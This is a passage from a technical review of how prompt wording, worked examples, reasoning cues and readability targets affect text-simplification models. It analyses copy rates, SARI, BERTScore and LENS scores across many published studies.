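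| P10, content preservation | 25.63 | 70% | 9.66 | 89.59 | 61.17 |

The template spread, which is the difference between the best and worst scores across the templates, is 11.57 SARI points, almost half the gap between the scores of exact copies and human rewrites. The two extremes come from P0 and P1, which a person might consider equivalent. P0 is a single word, and P1 expands it into a full sentence with an instruction to keep the meaning.

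Nearly all of the spread comes from copying. Across the eleven templates, SARI and the copy rate have a correlation of −0.99, and SARI falls by about 1.8 points for every ten percentage points of additional copying. A rough calculation separates the copies from the rest. Suppose every copied sentence scores 20.73, as in the Dehghan and colleagues figures, and E is the average score of the edited ones. For P1, which copied 75%:

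0.75 × 20.73 + 0.25 × E = 24.66, so E ≈ 36.5

With P6, Flan-T5-base copied 23% of sentences, and the same equation gives 38.4. Results for all eleven templates fall between about 36 and 39 for Flan-T5-base and between about 35 and 41 for Flan-T5-large. These figures are approximate because the equation treats SARI as a plain average over sentences and doesn't account for the possibility that the model mostly copies sentences that are already simple. Even so, the wording seems to have mainly affected whether Flan-T5-base edited a sentence, and to have had much less effect on how well its edits matched the references.

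SARI does not reveal what went wrong under P0. P0 beats P6 by 1.91 points, but its BERTScore is 58.13 against 88.27, and its LENS is 41.14 against 64.47. An average of 58 could mean that every output lost some of its meaning, or that most outputs were fine and the rest were useless. If good outputs score 88 and unrelated ones −8, for example, then 31% unrelated outputs would be enough:

0.69 × 88 + 0.31 × (−8) ≈ 58

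Which prompt looks best depends on the metric. P0 does best on SARI and Grade Level, though few people would choose it over P6 after reading the results. P1 does best on BERTScore, but it left three quarters of the sentences unchanged. P4 does best on LENS, ahead of P6 by a negligible 0.06. P4 and P6 are the most sensible choices because they do fairly well on every measure.

### Which instructions led to copying

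Flan-T5-base copied 70% of the ASSET sentences under P10, which tells the model to preserve all facts exactly, but only 31% under P4, which also tells it to keep all the original information. These results can't isolate whether such instructions discourage editing, because every template except P0 includes some instruction to keep the meaning or the information, and no two templates differ only in this respect.

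The wording of the request might matter more. Flan-T5-base copied 23% to 47% of the sentences under the six templates that contain the verb "rewrite" (P3 to P6, P8 and P9), and 70% to 75% under P1, P7 and P10, which use "simplify" or "apply" instead. The gap was similar on the medical texts, with 27% to 48% for the "rewrite" templates and 64% to 69% for the other three. P0 and P2 also had low copy rates without the verb, but P0 hardly contains an instruction and P2 has demonstrations. "Rewrite" implies that the output should differ from the input, which would explain the gap.

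The gap largely disappears in Flan-T5-large. With P1 and P10 it copied 40% of the ASSET sentences, but its copy rates with the "rewrite" templates ranged from 22% to 60%. The verb is therefore not a general explanation. A weakness of the design is that each strategy has only one wording, so a low score for P10 could come from the demand for exact facts, the verb, the capital letters in "ALL", or the list of entities, quantities and relations. Separating these causes would require testing several wordings of each strategy.

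The numeric readability target has the same limitation, but Flan-T5-large and Flan-T5-base both wrote easier text without it. With P8, which sets a target of about grade 6, Flan-T5-large copied 60% of the sentences and averaged grade 9.56, far above the target and hardly easier than the originals at 10.02. With P4, which has no numeric target, it copied 22% and averaged grade 8.28. Flan-T5-base averaged grade 8.62 with P4 and 9.10 with P8.

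Of the nine models, only T5-base and T5-large produced text below grade 6 with P8, at 0.00 and 0.30. Their LENS scores were 0.48 and 3.42, so the low grades reflect broken text rather than easy text. ProphetNet was close to the target at 6.27, and Pegasus-large was far above it at 16.22.

A template's rank depended more on the model than on the test set. Ranking the eleven templates by SARI gives almost the same order on ASSET and on the medical texts. The Spearman correlation between the two orders, which is 1 when they are identical, is 0.96 for Flan-T5-base and 0.97 for Flan-T5-large. But the correlation between the two model sizes is only 0.57 on ASSET and 0.62 on the medical texts. On ASSET, for example, P8 ranks fourth for the smaller model and tenth for the larger one. A prompt chosen on one dataset may therefore work on another, but it needs testing again when the model changes.

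### BART and Pegasus-large

BART copied most of its inputs under every template except P2. Its copy rate was generally lower for longer instructions and had little to do with what the instructions meant. On ASSET, BART-base copied 93% of the sentences with P0, 90% with P1, 84% with P10, 77% with P3 and 70% with P9. BART-large's copy rate fell from 92% to 69% in nearly the same order.

One possible explanation is that BART repeated its entire input, including the instruction. If the software removed the instruction before scoring, most outputs would count as exact copies. But the 64-token limit would cut off the ends of the longest sentences, and a longer instruction would leave less room for the sentence.

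P2 fits this account because its instruction and demonstrations put 89 words before the test sentence, so a model that repeated its input would run out of tokens before reaching that sentence. With P2, BART-base had a copy rate of zero, a BERTScore of −6.92 and a LENS score of 4.76, which all suggest that its output was unrelated to the source. The scores alone can't confirm the explanation, and BART-large's BERTScore of 30.91 with P2 on ASSET suggests that its outputs had something in common with the references.

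BART-base's SARI rose from 21.44 with P0 to 26.88 with P9, but if the explanation is right, some of that gain came from cutting sentences short. Its BERTScore fell from 90.80 to 86.59. The unrelated text it wrote with P2 had a SARI of 26.70, almost as high as with its best template. On the medical texts, its SARI with P9 was 33.44, practically the same as its fine-tuned version's, even though it copied 59% of them.

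Pegasus-large failed in two different ways, depending on the template. It copied between 77% and 86% of the ASSET sentences with P0, P1, P7 and P10, and none with the other seven templates. Its outputs did not become simpler when it stopped copying. With six of those seven templates, the average grade rose to between 11 and 16, above that of the source. Perhaps the model attached parts of the instruction to the sentence, which would make the output longer and harder to read. All eleven SARI scores lie between 23.12 and 26.37, so anyone who looked only at SARI would conclude that wording has little effect on Pegasus-large.

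### T5 and the scores of broken text

T5-base shows how SARI can rise while the text gets worse. With P0, it had a SARI of 29.11, a BERTScore of 81.96 and a LENS of 49.27. With the longer instruction in P1, SARI rose to 32.25, but BERTScore fell to 18.53 and LENS to 14.70. Someone tuning a prompt by SARI alone would have counted this as a three-point improvement.

Three other templates, P3, P6 and P8, ruined the output almost completely. With them, T5-base had a LENS below 1 and a negative BERTScore on ASSET. Its Grade Level was 0.00 on all three test sets, which suggests that the outputs were either empty or very short fragments whose negative grades the software reported as zero. Its SARI with P3 was still 23.03, slightly higher than that of BART-base's copies.

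Nearly all of T5-base's SARI of 23.03 probably came from deletion. If the model kept and added nothing useful, its delete score would have to be about 69, because SARI is the average of the keep, add and delete scores. That is higher than the human rewrites' 58.76, but plausible for a text that discards nearly every word of the source.

Whether copies or broken text score higher depends on the test set:

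| Test set | BART-base with P0: copy rate | BART-base with P0: SARI | T5-base with P3: SARI |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASSET | 93% | 21.44 | 23.03 |
| Medical texts | 86% | 24.68 | 26.30 |
| News sentences | 93% | 27.36 | 16.36 |

The news references are light edits of the source texts, so a system that copies the source scores higher on that test set, and a system whose output keeps none of the source's content scores lower. The ranking of these two useless systems can therefore reverse between test sets, even though neither has become better at simplifying.

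T5-large's failure is harder to recognize from SARI because its scores are high with every template. On ASSET they range from 31.86 to 36.18, and the top score is shared by two very different prompts, P2, which uses demonstrations, and P7, which uses transformation cues. Their LENS scores are 5.07 and 5.12. Their BERTScores (44.43 and 36.22) suggest that some of the source's content survived, while their low grades (4.79 and 3.29) suggest that it survived in short pieces.

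On the medical texts, T5-large with P7 has a SARI of 38.22, the highest of any model in the study, prompted or fine-tuned. Its BERTScore is 10.99 and its LENS is 3.54. LENS may be unreliable on medical text, but with both scores this low, these are very unlikely to be the best simplifications in the grid.

### The best template for each model

The next table lists the template with the highest SARI for each model on ASSET, along with its other scores:

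| Model | Best SARI | Worst SARI | Template spread | Copy rate of best | BERTScore of best | LENS of best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART-base | 26.88 (P9) | 21.44 (P0) | 5.44 | 70% | 86.59 | 51.58 |
| BART-large | 31.61 (P2) | 21.81 (P0) | 9.80 | 0% | 30.91 | 12.28 |
| T5-base | 35.05 (P9) | 23.03 (P3) | 12.02 | 1% | 22.16 | 30.00 |
| T5-large | 36.18 (P2, tied with P7) | 31.86 (P1) | 4.32 | 0% | 44.43 | 5.07 |
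| Flan-T5-base | 36.23 (P0) | 24.66 (P1) | 11.57 | 13% | 58.13 | 41.14 |
| Flan-T5-large | 36.31 (P4) | 26.00 (P7) | 10.31 | 22% | 86.79 | 66.31 |
| Pegasus-large | 26.37 (P2) | 23.12 (P9) | 3.25 | 0% | 19.66 | 30.97 |
| Pegasus-xsum | 34.52 (P8) | 25.12 (P2) | 9.40 | 6% | 37.17 | 57.97 |
| ProphetNet | 37.76 (P0) | 32.40 (P2) | 5.36 | 16% | 62.30 | 51.60 |

No template is best for most models. P2 has the highest SARI for three models, counting a tie for T5-large, and the lowest for two. P0 has the highest SARI for two models and the lowest for two others. Flan-T5-large is the only model whose best template, P4, combines a low copy rate with a BERTScore above 80. P4 also gives this model its highest SARI and LENS scores on both the medical texts and the news sentences, which makes this pairing the most consistent success in the study.

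Scores for T5-large and Pegasus-large vary least across templates, but neither model produced good simplifications with any of them. The ten-point spread for Flan-T5-large is more useful because it separates prompts that mostly work from prompts that mostly lead to copying.

ProphetNet's BERTScore of 62.30 is low, but the model's lowercase output probably reduces its similarity to the references, and even the fine-tuned version scores only 67.82. Large differences between ProphetNet's templates barely show in SARI. P4's SARI of 37.36 is only 0.40 below P0's, but its BERTScore is 27.18. ProphetNet's copy rates are suspect because all twelve published values for ASSET, including the fine-tuned version's, are identical to those for the medical texts. Two different datasets are very unlikely to produce identical values, so one column may have replaced the other by mistake.

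Pegasus-xsum was the only model that had its best SARI with the numeric readability target. Its BERTScore with P8 was only 37.17, so this is weak evidence that it understood the target. It may have written short, news-like summaries whatever the instruction.

The summary tables in Cohen and colleagues' paper keep only two templates per model: the one with the highest SARI and the one with the highest LENS. The problems with this selection can be seen only in the full tables. For the weaker models, the selected templates fail in opposite ways. On ASSET, T5-large's highest-SARI template produced broken text, while BART-base's highest-LENS template was the one with which it copied the most. The summary also lists P9 as BART-large's best template by SARI, at 27.14, although the full table gives 31.61 for P2. Leaving out poor text may be sensible, but the same summary includes T5-large's P2, which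 has an even lower LENS.

### What the results leave open

P3 is a weak test of reasoning cues because Cohen and colleagues describe no step that removes the list of hard words before scoring. A model that listed the words as instructed would also use some of its 64 tokens on the list, and the ban on repeating any three-token sequence could prevent it from reusing a phrase from the list.

The Flan-T5 models seem to have avoided these problems by ignoring the first half of the instruction. With P3 on ASSET, Flan-T5-base returned 35% of the sentences unchanged, so those outputs contained no list. Its BERTScore of 88.50 was about the same as with P4 or P6, which suggests that lists were rare in the other outputs too. For these models, P3 probably worked as one more instruction to rewrite in simpler language, so its score is little evidence of whether working through steps would help.

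P2 is only a slightly better test of demonstrations. For five of the seven models without instruction tuning, it gave the lowest BERTScore of any template on ASSET. The two Flan-T5 models did well with it, with copy rates of 31% and 32%, but other templates gave them higher SARI scores. P2 used the same three pairs for every model, so it is not possible to tell from the results whether different examples would have worked better.

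The models are also small and old. *PIAST* (Batorski and Swoboda, 2025) tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which is about nine times the size of Flan-T5-large, on ASSET. With a hand-written instruction, the model reached a SARI of 43.77, higher than any result in the eleven-template grid. The model then wrote demonstrations for its own prompt, and a program repeatedly identified the least useful one and replaced, dropped or kept it, whichever scored best. This search reached 54.52 after about 18 minutes, and a longer search reached 55.06.

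These scores are about ten points higher than the 44.89 for human rewrites. Batorski and Swoboda may have used a different version of SARI, or the search may have found examples that suit the metric more than they help readers, so their numbers are not directly comparable with those for the nine smaller models. Within their own experiment, SARI rose by 10.75 points when they added the demonstrations found by the shorter search. That gain is nearly as large as Flan-T5-base's full range across templates, so a larger and newer model can still depend heavily on its prompt.

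## Experiments that add worked examples or reasoning cues

The eleven templates of Cohen and colleagues combine several elements, but other researchers have kept most of the prompt fixed and changed only the demonstrations or only the reasoning cue. In their experiments, demonstrations usually improve simplification scores, partly by showing the model how much to change the text. Reasoning cues help a lot with arithmetic but much less with writing tasks.

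### The layout of the examples

Kew and colleagues gave three randomly chosen demonstrations to their 44 models, which had between 60 million and 176 billion parameters. Their three prompts make it possible to separate layout from instruction:

| Prompt | Instruction | Layout of the examples |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Short: rewrite in simple sentences and keep the meaning | Lines labeled "Complex:" and "Simple:" |
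| 1 | Same as prompt 0 | Running text: one sentence "can be simplified as follows", then the other |
| 2 | Long: the guidance that ASSET's writers received on synonyms, deletion and splitting | Lines labeled "Complex:" and "Simple:" |

The models sampled their words at random, so Kew and colleagues ran each combination with three random seeds and pooled the results. On ASSET, both prompts with labeled lines did slightly better than the one with running text, mostly on BERTScore. Kew and colleagues conclude that labeled lines preserve meaning better, but part of the advantage may come from lighter editing, which also raises BERTScore.

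The same model with the same number of examples can score very differently in two studies. Flan-T5-base had a SARI of 41.40 on ASSET with prompt 2, but 31.30 with P2, the three-example template of Cohen and colleagues. Decoding may explain much of this gap, since Cohen and colleagues used beam search, which can favor copying. The instructions and examples also differed.

### The number, choice and order of examples

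All of Kew and colleagues' prompts contain demonstrations, so their results do not show how much the demonstrations helped. Vadlamannati and Şahin (2023), in *Metric-Based In-context Learning*, included a prompt without any. They tested three sizes of GPT-3 with up to 20 examples, which they picked either at random or by a score. To pick by SARI, they treated each human rewrite in the validation data as if a model had written it, scored it against the other rewrites of the same sentence, and used the highest-scoring pairs. The largest model, with 175 billion parameters, got these SARI scores:

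| Examples in the prompt | ASSET | TurkCorpus |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.49 | 32.17 |
| Random, average | 45.33 | 40.32 |
| Random, best run | 46.93 | 43.14 |
| Picked by SARI, average | 46.63 | 41.78 |
| Picked by SARI, best run | 47.94 | 43.46 |

On ASSET, adding randomly chosen examples raised scores by 6.84 points on average, and choosing them by SARI added only another 1.30. Each best score is the highest of many runs, so it overstates what a user could expect from a prompt chosen in advance.

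The top score came from 15 examples on ASSET but from 6 on TurkCorpus. To test order, Vadlamannati and Şahin arranged sets of 6 to 15 examples from best to worst, from worst to best, and at random. Reordering changed SARI least when they had picked the examples by SARI, so good examples seem to make order less important.

Examples that keep the source's meaning but change little of its wording can teach a model to leave text unchanged. The example pairs picked by BERTScore had rewrites that hardly differed from their sources. One rewrite of a sentence about a cocoa machine only changed "developed" to "created". These examples gave the largest model its lowest SARI scores, and adding more of them tended to lower the scores further. With 15, the model returned one difficult test sentence unchanged. Some of the examples picked by SARI split sentences, and the model then split sentences more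 often.

Examples from a different collection than the test sentences also sometimes worked better. On TurkCorpus, prompts with 15 examples from ASSET scored 42.37, compared with 41.48 for prompts with 15 from TurkCorpus, perhaps because ASSET's writers edited more freely. All these results depend on SARI, which Vadlamannati and Şahin used both to choose examples and to judge the output, without asking people to rate it.

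Examples had less consistent effects on smaller models. The 13-billion-parameter model's score rose from 30.45 without examples to 41.9 with 15 pairs in which the rewrite was much shorter than the source. The smallest model, with 6.7 billion parameters, tended to make few changes whichever examples it received.

### Wrong outputs and format instructions

Min and colleagues found that random labels in the demonstrations did little harm to classification performance. In *The Impact of Demonstrations on Multilingual In-Context Learning*, Zhang, Gautam and colleagues (2024) repeated the test on tasks that included translation. They replaced the translation in each demonstration with a random one from the demonstration data and measured quality with ChrF++, which compares short sequences of characters and words in the output with those in a reference translation.

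| Model | Points lost translating from English | Points lost translating into English |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (pretrained only) | 4.79 | 8.34 |
| Llama 2-Chat | 1.13 | 1.53 |
| GPT-3.5 | 1.39 | 0.48 |
| GPT-4 | 1.24 | 0.64 |

Correct outputs therefore mattered in translation, especially for the model without instruction tuning. The same is plausible for simplification. Choosing the demonstrations most similar to the test sentence, instead of random ones, improved translation by 0.43 to 2.15 points. Across the study's nine datasets, which cover 56 languages, the first two to four demonstrations provided most of the benefit.

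Some of that benefit came from the models adding less extra text, not from learning the task. Without demonstrations, the chat models often began with a phrase such as "Sure! I can help you with that" or added an explanation, which lowers the score when a program compares the output with a short reference answer. Zhang and colleagues also tried to reduce the extra text by adding instructions about the output format.

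Under the new template, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did better on question answering without demonstrations than they had with four under the old template. The new template also made the content of the demonstrations matter less. On one dataset, wrong answers in the demonstrations had lowered GPT-4's score by 9.6 points, but with the format instructions, it scored 0.5 points higher when the answers were wrong than when they were right. Llama 2-Chat still needed demonstrations in most languages.

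Comparing zero-shot and few-shot prompts can exaggerate the value of examples if the zero-shot prompt does not specify the format. However, Zhang and colleagues did not test format instructions on translation. A short answer needs little more than the right format, but a simplified sentence also requires decisions about vocabulary, length and detail, which examples may convey better than instructions.

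### Retrieved examples for whole articles

Newer models can also benefit from demonstrations. In *Example-Guided Prompting for Document-Level Text Simplification*, Perstin, Färber and colleagues (2026) asked five models to turn advanced OneStopEnglish articles into elementary ones. They first compared three prompts without examples. The first was a plain instruction. The second listed five steps, such as identifying the main ideas and splitting long sentences. The third required models to keep all facts, names and numbers, use common words, and write no more than 12 to 15 words per sentence.

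They chose the constraint prompt because it had the highest SARI, and then added three examples to it. A program turned each article into a list of numbers representing its meaning and retrieved the three closest articles with their simplified versions, leaving out the article being tested. Each cell below gives SARI first and LENS second:

| Model | Plain instruction | Listed steps | Constraints | Constraints and retrieved examples |
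|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 35.45 / 55.23 | 36.26 / 51.71 | 39.78 / 53.67 | 44.84 / 70.72 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 33.82 / 67.58 | 34.01 / 64.22 | 38.14 / 57.53 | 42.51 / 64.93 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 39.66 / 74.65 | 37.47 / 72.34 | 43.52 / 69.07 | 43.78 / 72.38 |
| Sonar | 37.45 / 54.90 | 35.44 / 52.55 | 39.89 / 31.25 | 42.29 / 49.65 |
| Llama 3.2 | 34.04 / 73.91 | 34.13 / 64.72 | 34.20 / 69.45 | 28.53 / 35.92 |

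Perstin and colleagues report that the examples raised Claude Haiku 4.5's SARI from 40.78 to 44.84. The starting score is one point higher than the 39.78 in their prompt comparison, and the other models' starting scores also differ from that comparison, by 0.1 to 1.0 points. GPT-4o-mini's reported gain of 0.39 is therefore too small to mean much. The gains of about four points for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.0 Flash are more convincing.

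The results are less favorable when measured by LENS. The plain instruction had the highest LENS of the three prompts for every model, so choosing by LENS would have led to a different baseline. Adding examples to the constraint prompt raised LENS for four models, but only Claude Haiku 4.5 scored higher than it had with the plain instruction. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4o-mini and Sonar, the examples reversed only part of the drop caused by the constraints. LENS was trained on ratings of single sentences, so its scores for whole articles are less certain.

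Claude Haiku 4.5 also simplified the articles less when given the examples, lowering their Grade Level by 5.13, compared with 6.80 without examples. This fits the earlier evidence that models imitate the amount of editing in their examples.

The examples hurt Llama 3.2's performance. Its SARI fell by 5.78 points, its LENS fell by about half, and its output was 2.38 grades harder than the original articles. Three pairs of full articles make a long prompt, and the model may have mixed them up with the article it had to simplify, but Perstin and colleagues do not identify the cause. They also did not try random articles as examples, so it is unclear how much retrieval contributed. Random examples produced most of the gain in Vadlamannati and Şahin's experiment, and the same could be true here.

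A few worked examples are therefore worth trying for simplification if the model can handle the longer prompt and the examples show as much editing as the user wants. Their benefit is less certain when the model already follows format instructions well, and they can make the output worse when the model is weak or the examples barely change the original text.

### Sixteen ways to ask for reasoning

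A reasoning cue works differently from a demonstration. It makes the model write intermediate text, which then becomes part of the context for the answer. Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, tested sixteen wordings on MultiArith, a set of arithmetic word problems, with a version of GPT-3. These are some of the results:

| Added wording | Accuracy |
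|---|---|
| "Let's think step by step." | 78.7% |
| "First," | 77.3% |
| "Let's think" | 57.5% |
| "The answer is after the proof." | 45.7% |
| "Don't think. Just feel." | 18.8% |
| Nothing added | 17.7% |
| "Abrakadabra!" | 15.5% |
| "By using the fact that the earth is round," | 9.3% |

The nine wordings that encouraged reasoning all scored at least 45.7%, and none of the seven misleading or irrelevant ones scored above 18.8%. Meaning clearly mattered here, unlike in many of Webson and Pavlick's entailment experiments, but the best and worst of the nine still differed by 33 points.

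Demonstrations can also include reasoning. Accuracy reached 33.8% with eight example problems that didn't show the steps, and 93.0% with eight that did. But on CommonsenseQA, which tests everyday knowledge, adding "Let's think step by step" lowered accuracy from 68.8% to 64.6%. The wording was also ineffective for small models, even on arithmetic.

### Extracting the final answer

A reasoning cue also means that a program must find the answer in the output before scoring it, since the model may write three lines of arithmetic and then a number. Kojima and colleagues used a second prompt to extract the answer. It contained the model's own reasoning, followed by words such as "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is". They took the first number the model wrote in response, so they counted "probably 375 and 376" as 375.

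The wording of this extraction step can make reasoning appear to help. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, the model scored 12.7% without the cue and 54.8% with it, a gain of 42 points. With the simpler ending "The answer is", the gain disappeared, and the model scored 54.3% without the cue and 52.3% with it. The 12.7% score is far below chance, so the model probably failed to write a usable "yes" or "no" in most cases.

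In *Are Large Language Models Aligned with People's Social Intuitions for Human-Robot Interactions?* (2024), the researchers asked GPT-4 for a numerical rating and added the cue "Let's think step-by-step." Sometimes the model gave no reasoning, and sometimes it gave its reasons after the rating, when they could no longer affect it. A stricter instruction put the reasons first, but the results were still worse than without the cue.

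Extracting the answer from the model's reasoning is harder in simplification because the answer is an ordinary sentence, with no number or letter to search for. Leaving the reasoning in can greatly change the score. In the earlier SARI example, the source was "His acuity is poor", the reference was "His eyesight is bad", and the output "His eyesight is poor" scored 71.1. If the model listed the hard word first and the reasoning was left in, the scored output would be "Hard word: acuity. His eyesight is poor."

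| Part | The model | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add | hard, word, eyesight | 1/3 | 1/2 | 0.40 |
| Keep | acuity, his, is, poor | 2/4 | 2/2 | 0.67 |
| Delete | nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

SARI falls to 35.6, half its previous value, although the simplified sentence is unchanged. The model no longer gets credit for deleting "acuity" because the word appears in the list. P3, the reasoning template of Cohen and colleagues, exposes models to this penalty. Researchers can avoid it by asking the model to put a label before the final sentence and scoring only the text after the label, or by using separate prompts for the analysis and the rewriting.

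### Reasoning cues outside mathematics

In *To CoT or not to CoT?*, Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) collected 1,218 comparisons between reasoning prompts and direct answers from 110 papers. Reasoning raised the average score by 14.2 points on symbolic tasks such as sorting words, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On all other tasks, the average was 56.8 with reasoning and 56.1 without. They found the same pattern when they tested 14 models on 20 datasets. On MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, up to 95% of the gain came from items where the question or the model's output contained an equals sign.

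To find out why, they divided the problems into planning and execution. A model that wrote a plan and then answered directly gained relatively little on many datasets. It did much better when it also worked through the plan step by step, and usually better still when a program such as a Python interpreter carried out the plan. Reasoning therefore seems to help mainly by letting the model keep track of intermediate results, which simplifying a sentence seldom involves.

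Most of Sprague and colleagues' datasets have short answers, but one, BiGGen Bench, requires longer responses. They told the models to plan each response first, then gave only the response to another model to grade from 1 to 5. The share of responses that scored 4 or higher improved only mildly.

Reasoning cues add less to newer models, because many already reason before they answer. Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) found in *Prompting Science Report 2* that asking reasoning models to think step by step produced only marginal gains while increasing response time by 20% to 80%. Models without built-in reasoning improved modestly on average, but their answers became more variable.

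A cue can also harm a model that already performs well. Kirkpatrick and Sterken (2025), in *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models*, asked 28 models yes-or-no questions about rules with exceptions, such as whether Tweety flies if birds fly and Tweety is a bird. Among models that scored above 75% without a cue, adding one lowered accuracy by an average of 11.14%. This average may overstate the harm somewhat, because models selected for high scores have more room to fall than to rise. Demonstrations helped some models modestly.

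### Translation and summarization

Translation, like simplification, requires rewriting a text while keeping its meaning. Researchers can test the effect of reasoning fairly cleanly in models with built-in reasoning, because they can turn it on and off. *LLM Reasoning for Machine Translation* (2025) either allowed models up to 3,500 tokens of reasoning or suppressed it by adding an empty thinking section to the prompt. The quality of translations from English into ten languages was about the same in both conditions.

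Two studies differ on whether reasoning improves translation quality. *Unlocking Reasoning Capability on Machine Translation in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that reasoning lowered quality for almost all the languages and models tested. But *Testing the Deliteralization Hypothesis in Human and Machine Translation* (2026) reports that it improved MetricX, an error score that runs from 0 to 25, by 0.261 points for Gemma4-31B and 0.391 for Qwen3-32B.

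These improvements are small on a 25-point scale but considerable relative to what was left to gain. Gemma4-31B scored worse than the human translation, but reasoning narrowed the gap by 46%, from 0.566 points to 0.305. The real gap may be smaller, because the reference was an edited version of the human translation. The disagreement between the two studies may come partly from their use of different quality scores.

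*Understanding LLM Reasoning for Abstractive Summarization* (2025) found that the value of reasoning depended on whether the prompt had demonstrations. Without demonstrations, prompts with explicit reasoning produced the summaries closest to the references. With two demonstrations, the plain prompt did best, perhaps because the demonstrations gave the model the guidance about content and style that reasoning had provided.

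Methods whose summaries were closer to the references, as measured by BERTScore, tended to be less factually faithful. The correlation between BERTScore and a measure of faithfulness was −0.685 across the methods, and most of the explicit reasoning methods had high BERTScores. GPT-5, which reasons internally, was the most faithful with and without demonstrations.

*Reasoning or Not?* (2025) compared models with and without built-in reasoning on dialogue summarization. The models without it did better on almost all automatic measures, but other differences in training could explain the result, because the study compared different models rather than switching reasoning on and off in one model.

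### Working in steps on simplification

Dahan, Toledano and colleagues (2026), in *Translate or Simplify First*, asked models to translate and simplify sentences between English and French. One prompt asked for both at once. The others made the model translate first or simplify first, either within one prompt or in two consecutive prompts. These are GPT-3.5's results on ASSET, where BLEU measures how many runs of words the output shares with the references:

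| Method | SARI | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Both at once | 39.18 | 66.09 |
| Translate, then simplify, in one prompt | 42.56 | 57.11 |
| Simplify, then translate, in one prompt | 41.75 | 59.47 |
| Translate, then simplify, in two prompts | 42.86 | 51.89 |
| Simplify, then translate, in two prompts | 43.68 | 48.03 |

Three other models, from the GPT-4o, Gemini and DeepSeek families, showed almost the same pattern. In 15 of the 16 comparisons with the direct prompt, working in steps raised SARI and lowered BLEU, probably because a separate simplification step leads the model to edit more heavily. Dahan and colleagues treat the direct prompt's higher BLEU as a sign of better-preserved meaning, although BLEU also penalizes legitimate rewording.

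Compared with the plain instruction, the five-step prompt of Perstin and colleagues changed SARI by between −2.19 and +0.81 points and lowered LENS for all five models. The prompt did not ask the models to write out their reasoning, and one step told them to remove or shorten secondary details, so it is only an indirect test of a reasoning cue. *Progressive Document-level Text Simplification via Large Language Models* (2025) reports that, in a system that simplifies long documents in stages, guiding a model through its reasoning can improve revisions.

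A reasoning cue is therefore most likely to help when the task has intermediate results to track and the model is capable but does not already reason without a cue. Simplification rarely involves such intermediate results. Dividing the work into steps may still help when the direct output is too close to the source, but heavier editing also gives the model more chances to change the meaning.

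## Experiments on readability targets and orders to preserve content

A plain request to simplify doesn't specify how much to simplify or what the model may leave out. Readability targets and content-preservation constraints are meant to specify this, but neither worked reliably in Cohen and colleagues' study. Their small models often missed the readability target in P8 and copied many sentences under the content-preservation constraint in P10. Larger models follow readability targets better, but often don't simplify enough to meet them. There is surprisingly little evidence on content-preservation constraints.

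### Eight levels for the same passage

In 2023, Farajidizaji and colleagues asked two models to rewrite each of 4,724 passages, which averaged 179 words, at eight levels of Flesch Reading Ease. The targets ranged from 5, for university graduates, to 95, for fifth graders. Each was roughly the midpoint of a band in the standard Flesch table. For the easiest band, the prompt asked for text "easily understood by an average 11-year old student".

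| System | Rank correlation with the targets | Typical error, in points | In the requested band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying the source | 0 | 35.4 | 12.5% |
| ChatGPT, one pass | 87.5% | 19.4 | 23.1% |
| ChatGPT, two passes | 86.0% | 19.2 | 24.2% |
| Llama 2 (7 billion parameters) | 73.3% | 23.6 | 20.6% |

The rank correlation compares the order of a passage's eight versions with the order requested. Copying the passage unchanged gets 12.5% in the last column because the original falls in one of the eight bands. ChatGPT (then GPT-3.5 Turbo) usually changed the text's readability in the right direction but by the wrong amount.

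The distance depended on the source. For the easiest target, Farajidizaji and colleagues fitted this line to ChatGPT's results:

Reading Ease of output = 0.36 × Reading Ease of source + 50.3

A hard source with a score of 30 would come out at about 61, and an easy one with a score of 80 at about 79, both below the requested band of 90 to 100. With perfect control, the slope would be zero and every output would score about 95. For the hardest target, the slope was 0.29 and the constant 14.8. A passage that starts at 60 would therefore end up between about 32 and 72, depending on the target, although the targets range from 5 to 95.

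One likely reason is that the prompts asked for a paraphrase. The output takes its names, technical terms and order of ideas from the source, along with many long words and their syllables. The model also receives no measurement of its own text, so it has no feedback showing that a passage has stopped at 61. Farajidizaji and colleagues tried sending the output through ChatGPT again with the same prompt, expecting a closer starting point to make the target easier to reach. This reduced the slope for the easiest target to 0.31 but raised it for the hardest to 0.41, and accuracy improved by only about one point.

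### Describing the target level in more detail

Perhaps the models needed a better description of the target. Barayan, Camacho-Collados and Alva-Manchego (2024) tested this in *Analysing Zero-Shot Readability-Controlled Sentence Simplification* with the Common European Framework of Reference (CEFR), which divides language learners into six levels, from A1 (beginner) to C2. They asked models to simplify 401 sentences from levels B2, C1 and C2 to B1, A2 and A1.

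The four prompts shared the same instructions. The first named only the target level. The others added a description of what readers at that level can understand, three example sentences at that level, or both. The examples were not paired with harder originals, so they showed the desired result but not how to rewrite a sentence.

A classifier then estimated the level of each output. The table gives the percentage of outputs within one level of the target, which was 24.15% for exact copies of the sources:

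| Model | Level only | With description | With examples | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 51.68 | 52.04 | 50.73 | 52.45 |
| Llama 3 (8 billion parameters) | 44.81 | 46.33 | 46.35 | 48.21 |
| OpenChat 3.5 | 42.87 | 45.08 | 43.11 | 44.00 |
| Mistral 7B | 41.40 | 41.65 | 40.23 | 42.01 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 39.87 | 41.51 | 42.12 | 43.34 |
| Flan-T5-base | 28.01 | 27.60 | 29.01 | 30.34 |

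The choice of model mattered much more than the extra information. Adding both kinds of detail raised GPT-4 Turbo's score by less than one point and the scores of Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 Turbo by about three and a half points. Results typically varied by about a point between repeated runs, so the smallest differences mean little. For Flan-T5-base, the longest prompt also reduced copying from 30% to 20%.

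The distance between the source and target levels had a clearer effect. Errors were smallest when the models simplified a sentence from B2 to B1 and largest from C2 to A1. Huynh and Cao (2025), in *OUNLP at TSAR 2025 Shared Task*, found the same effect and responded by simplifying in several rounds.

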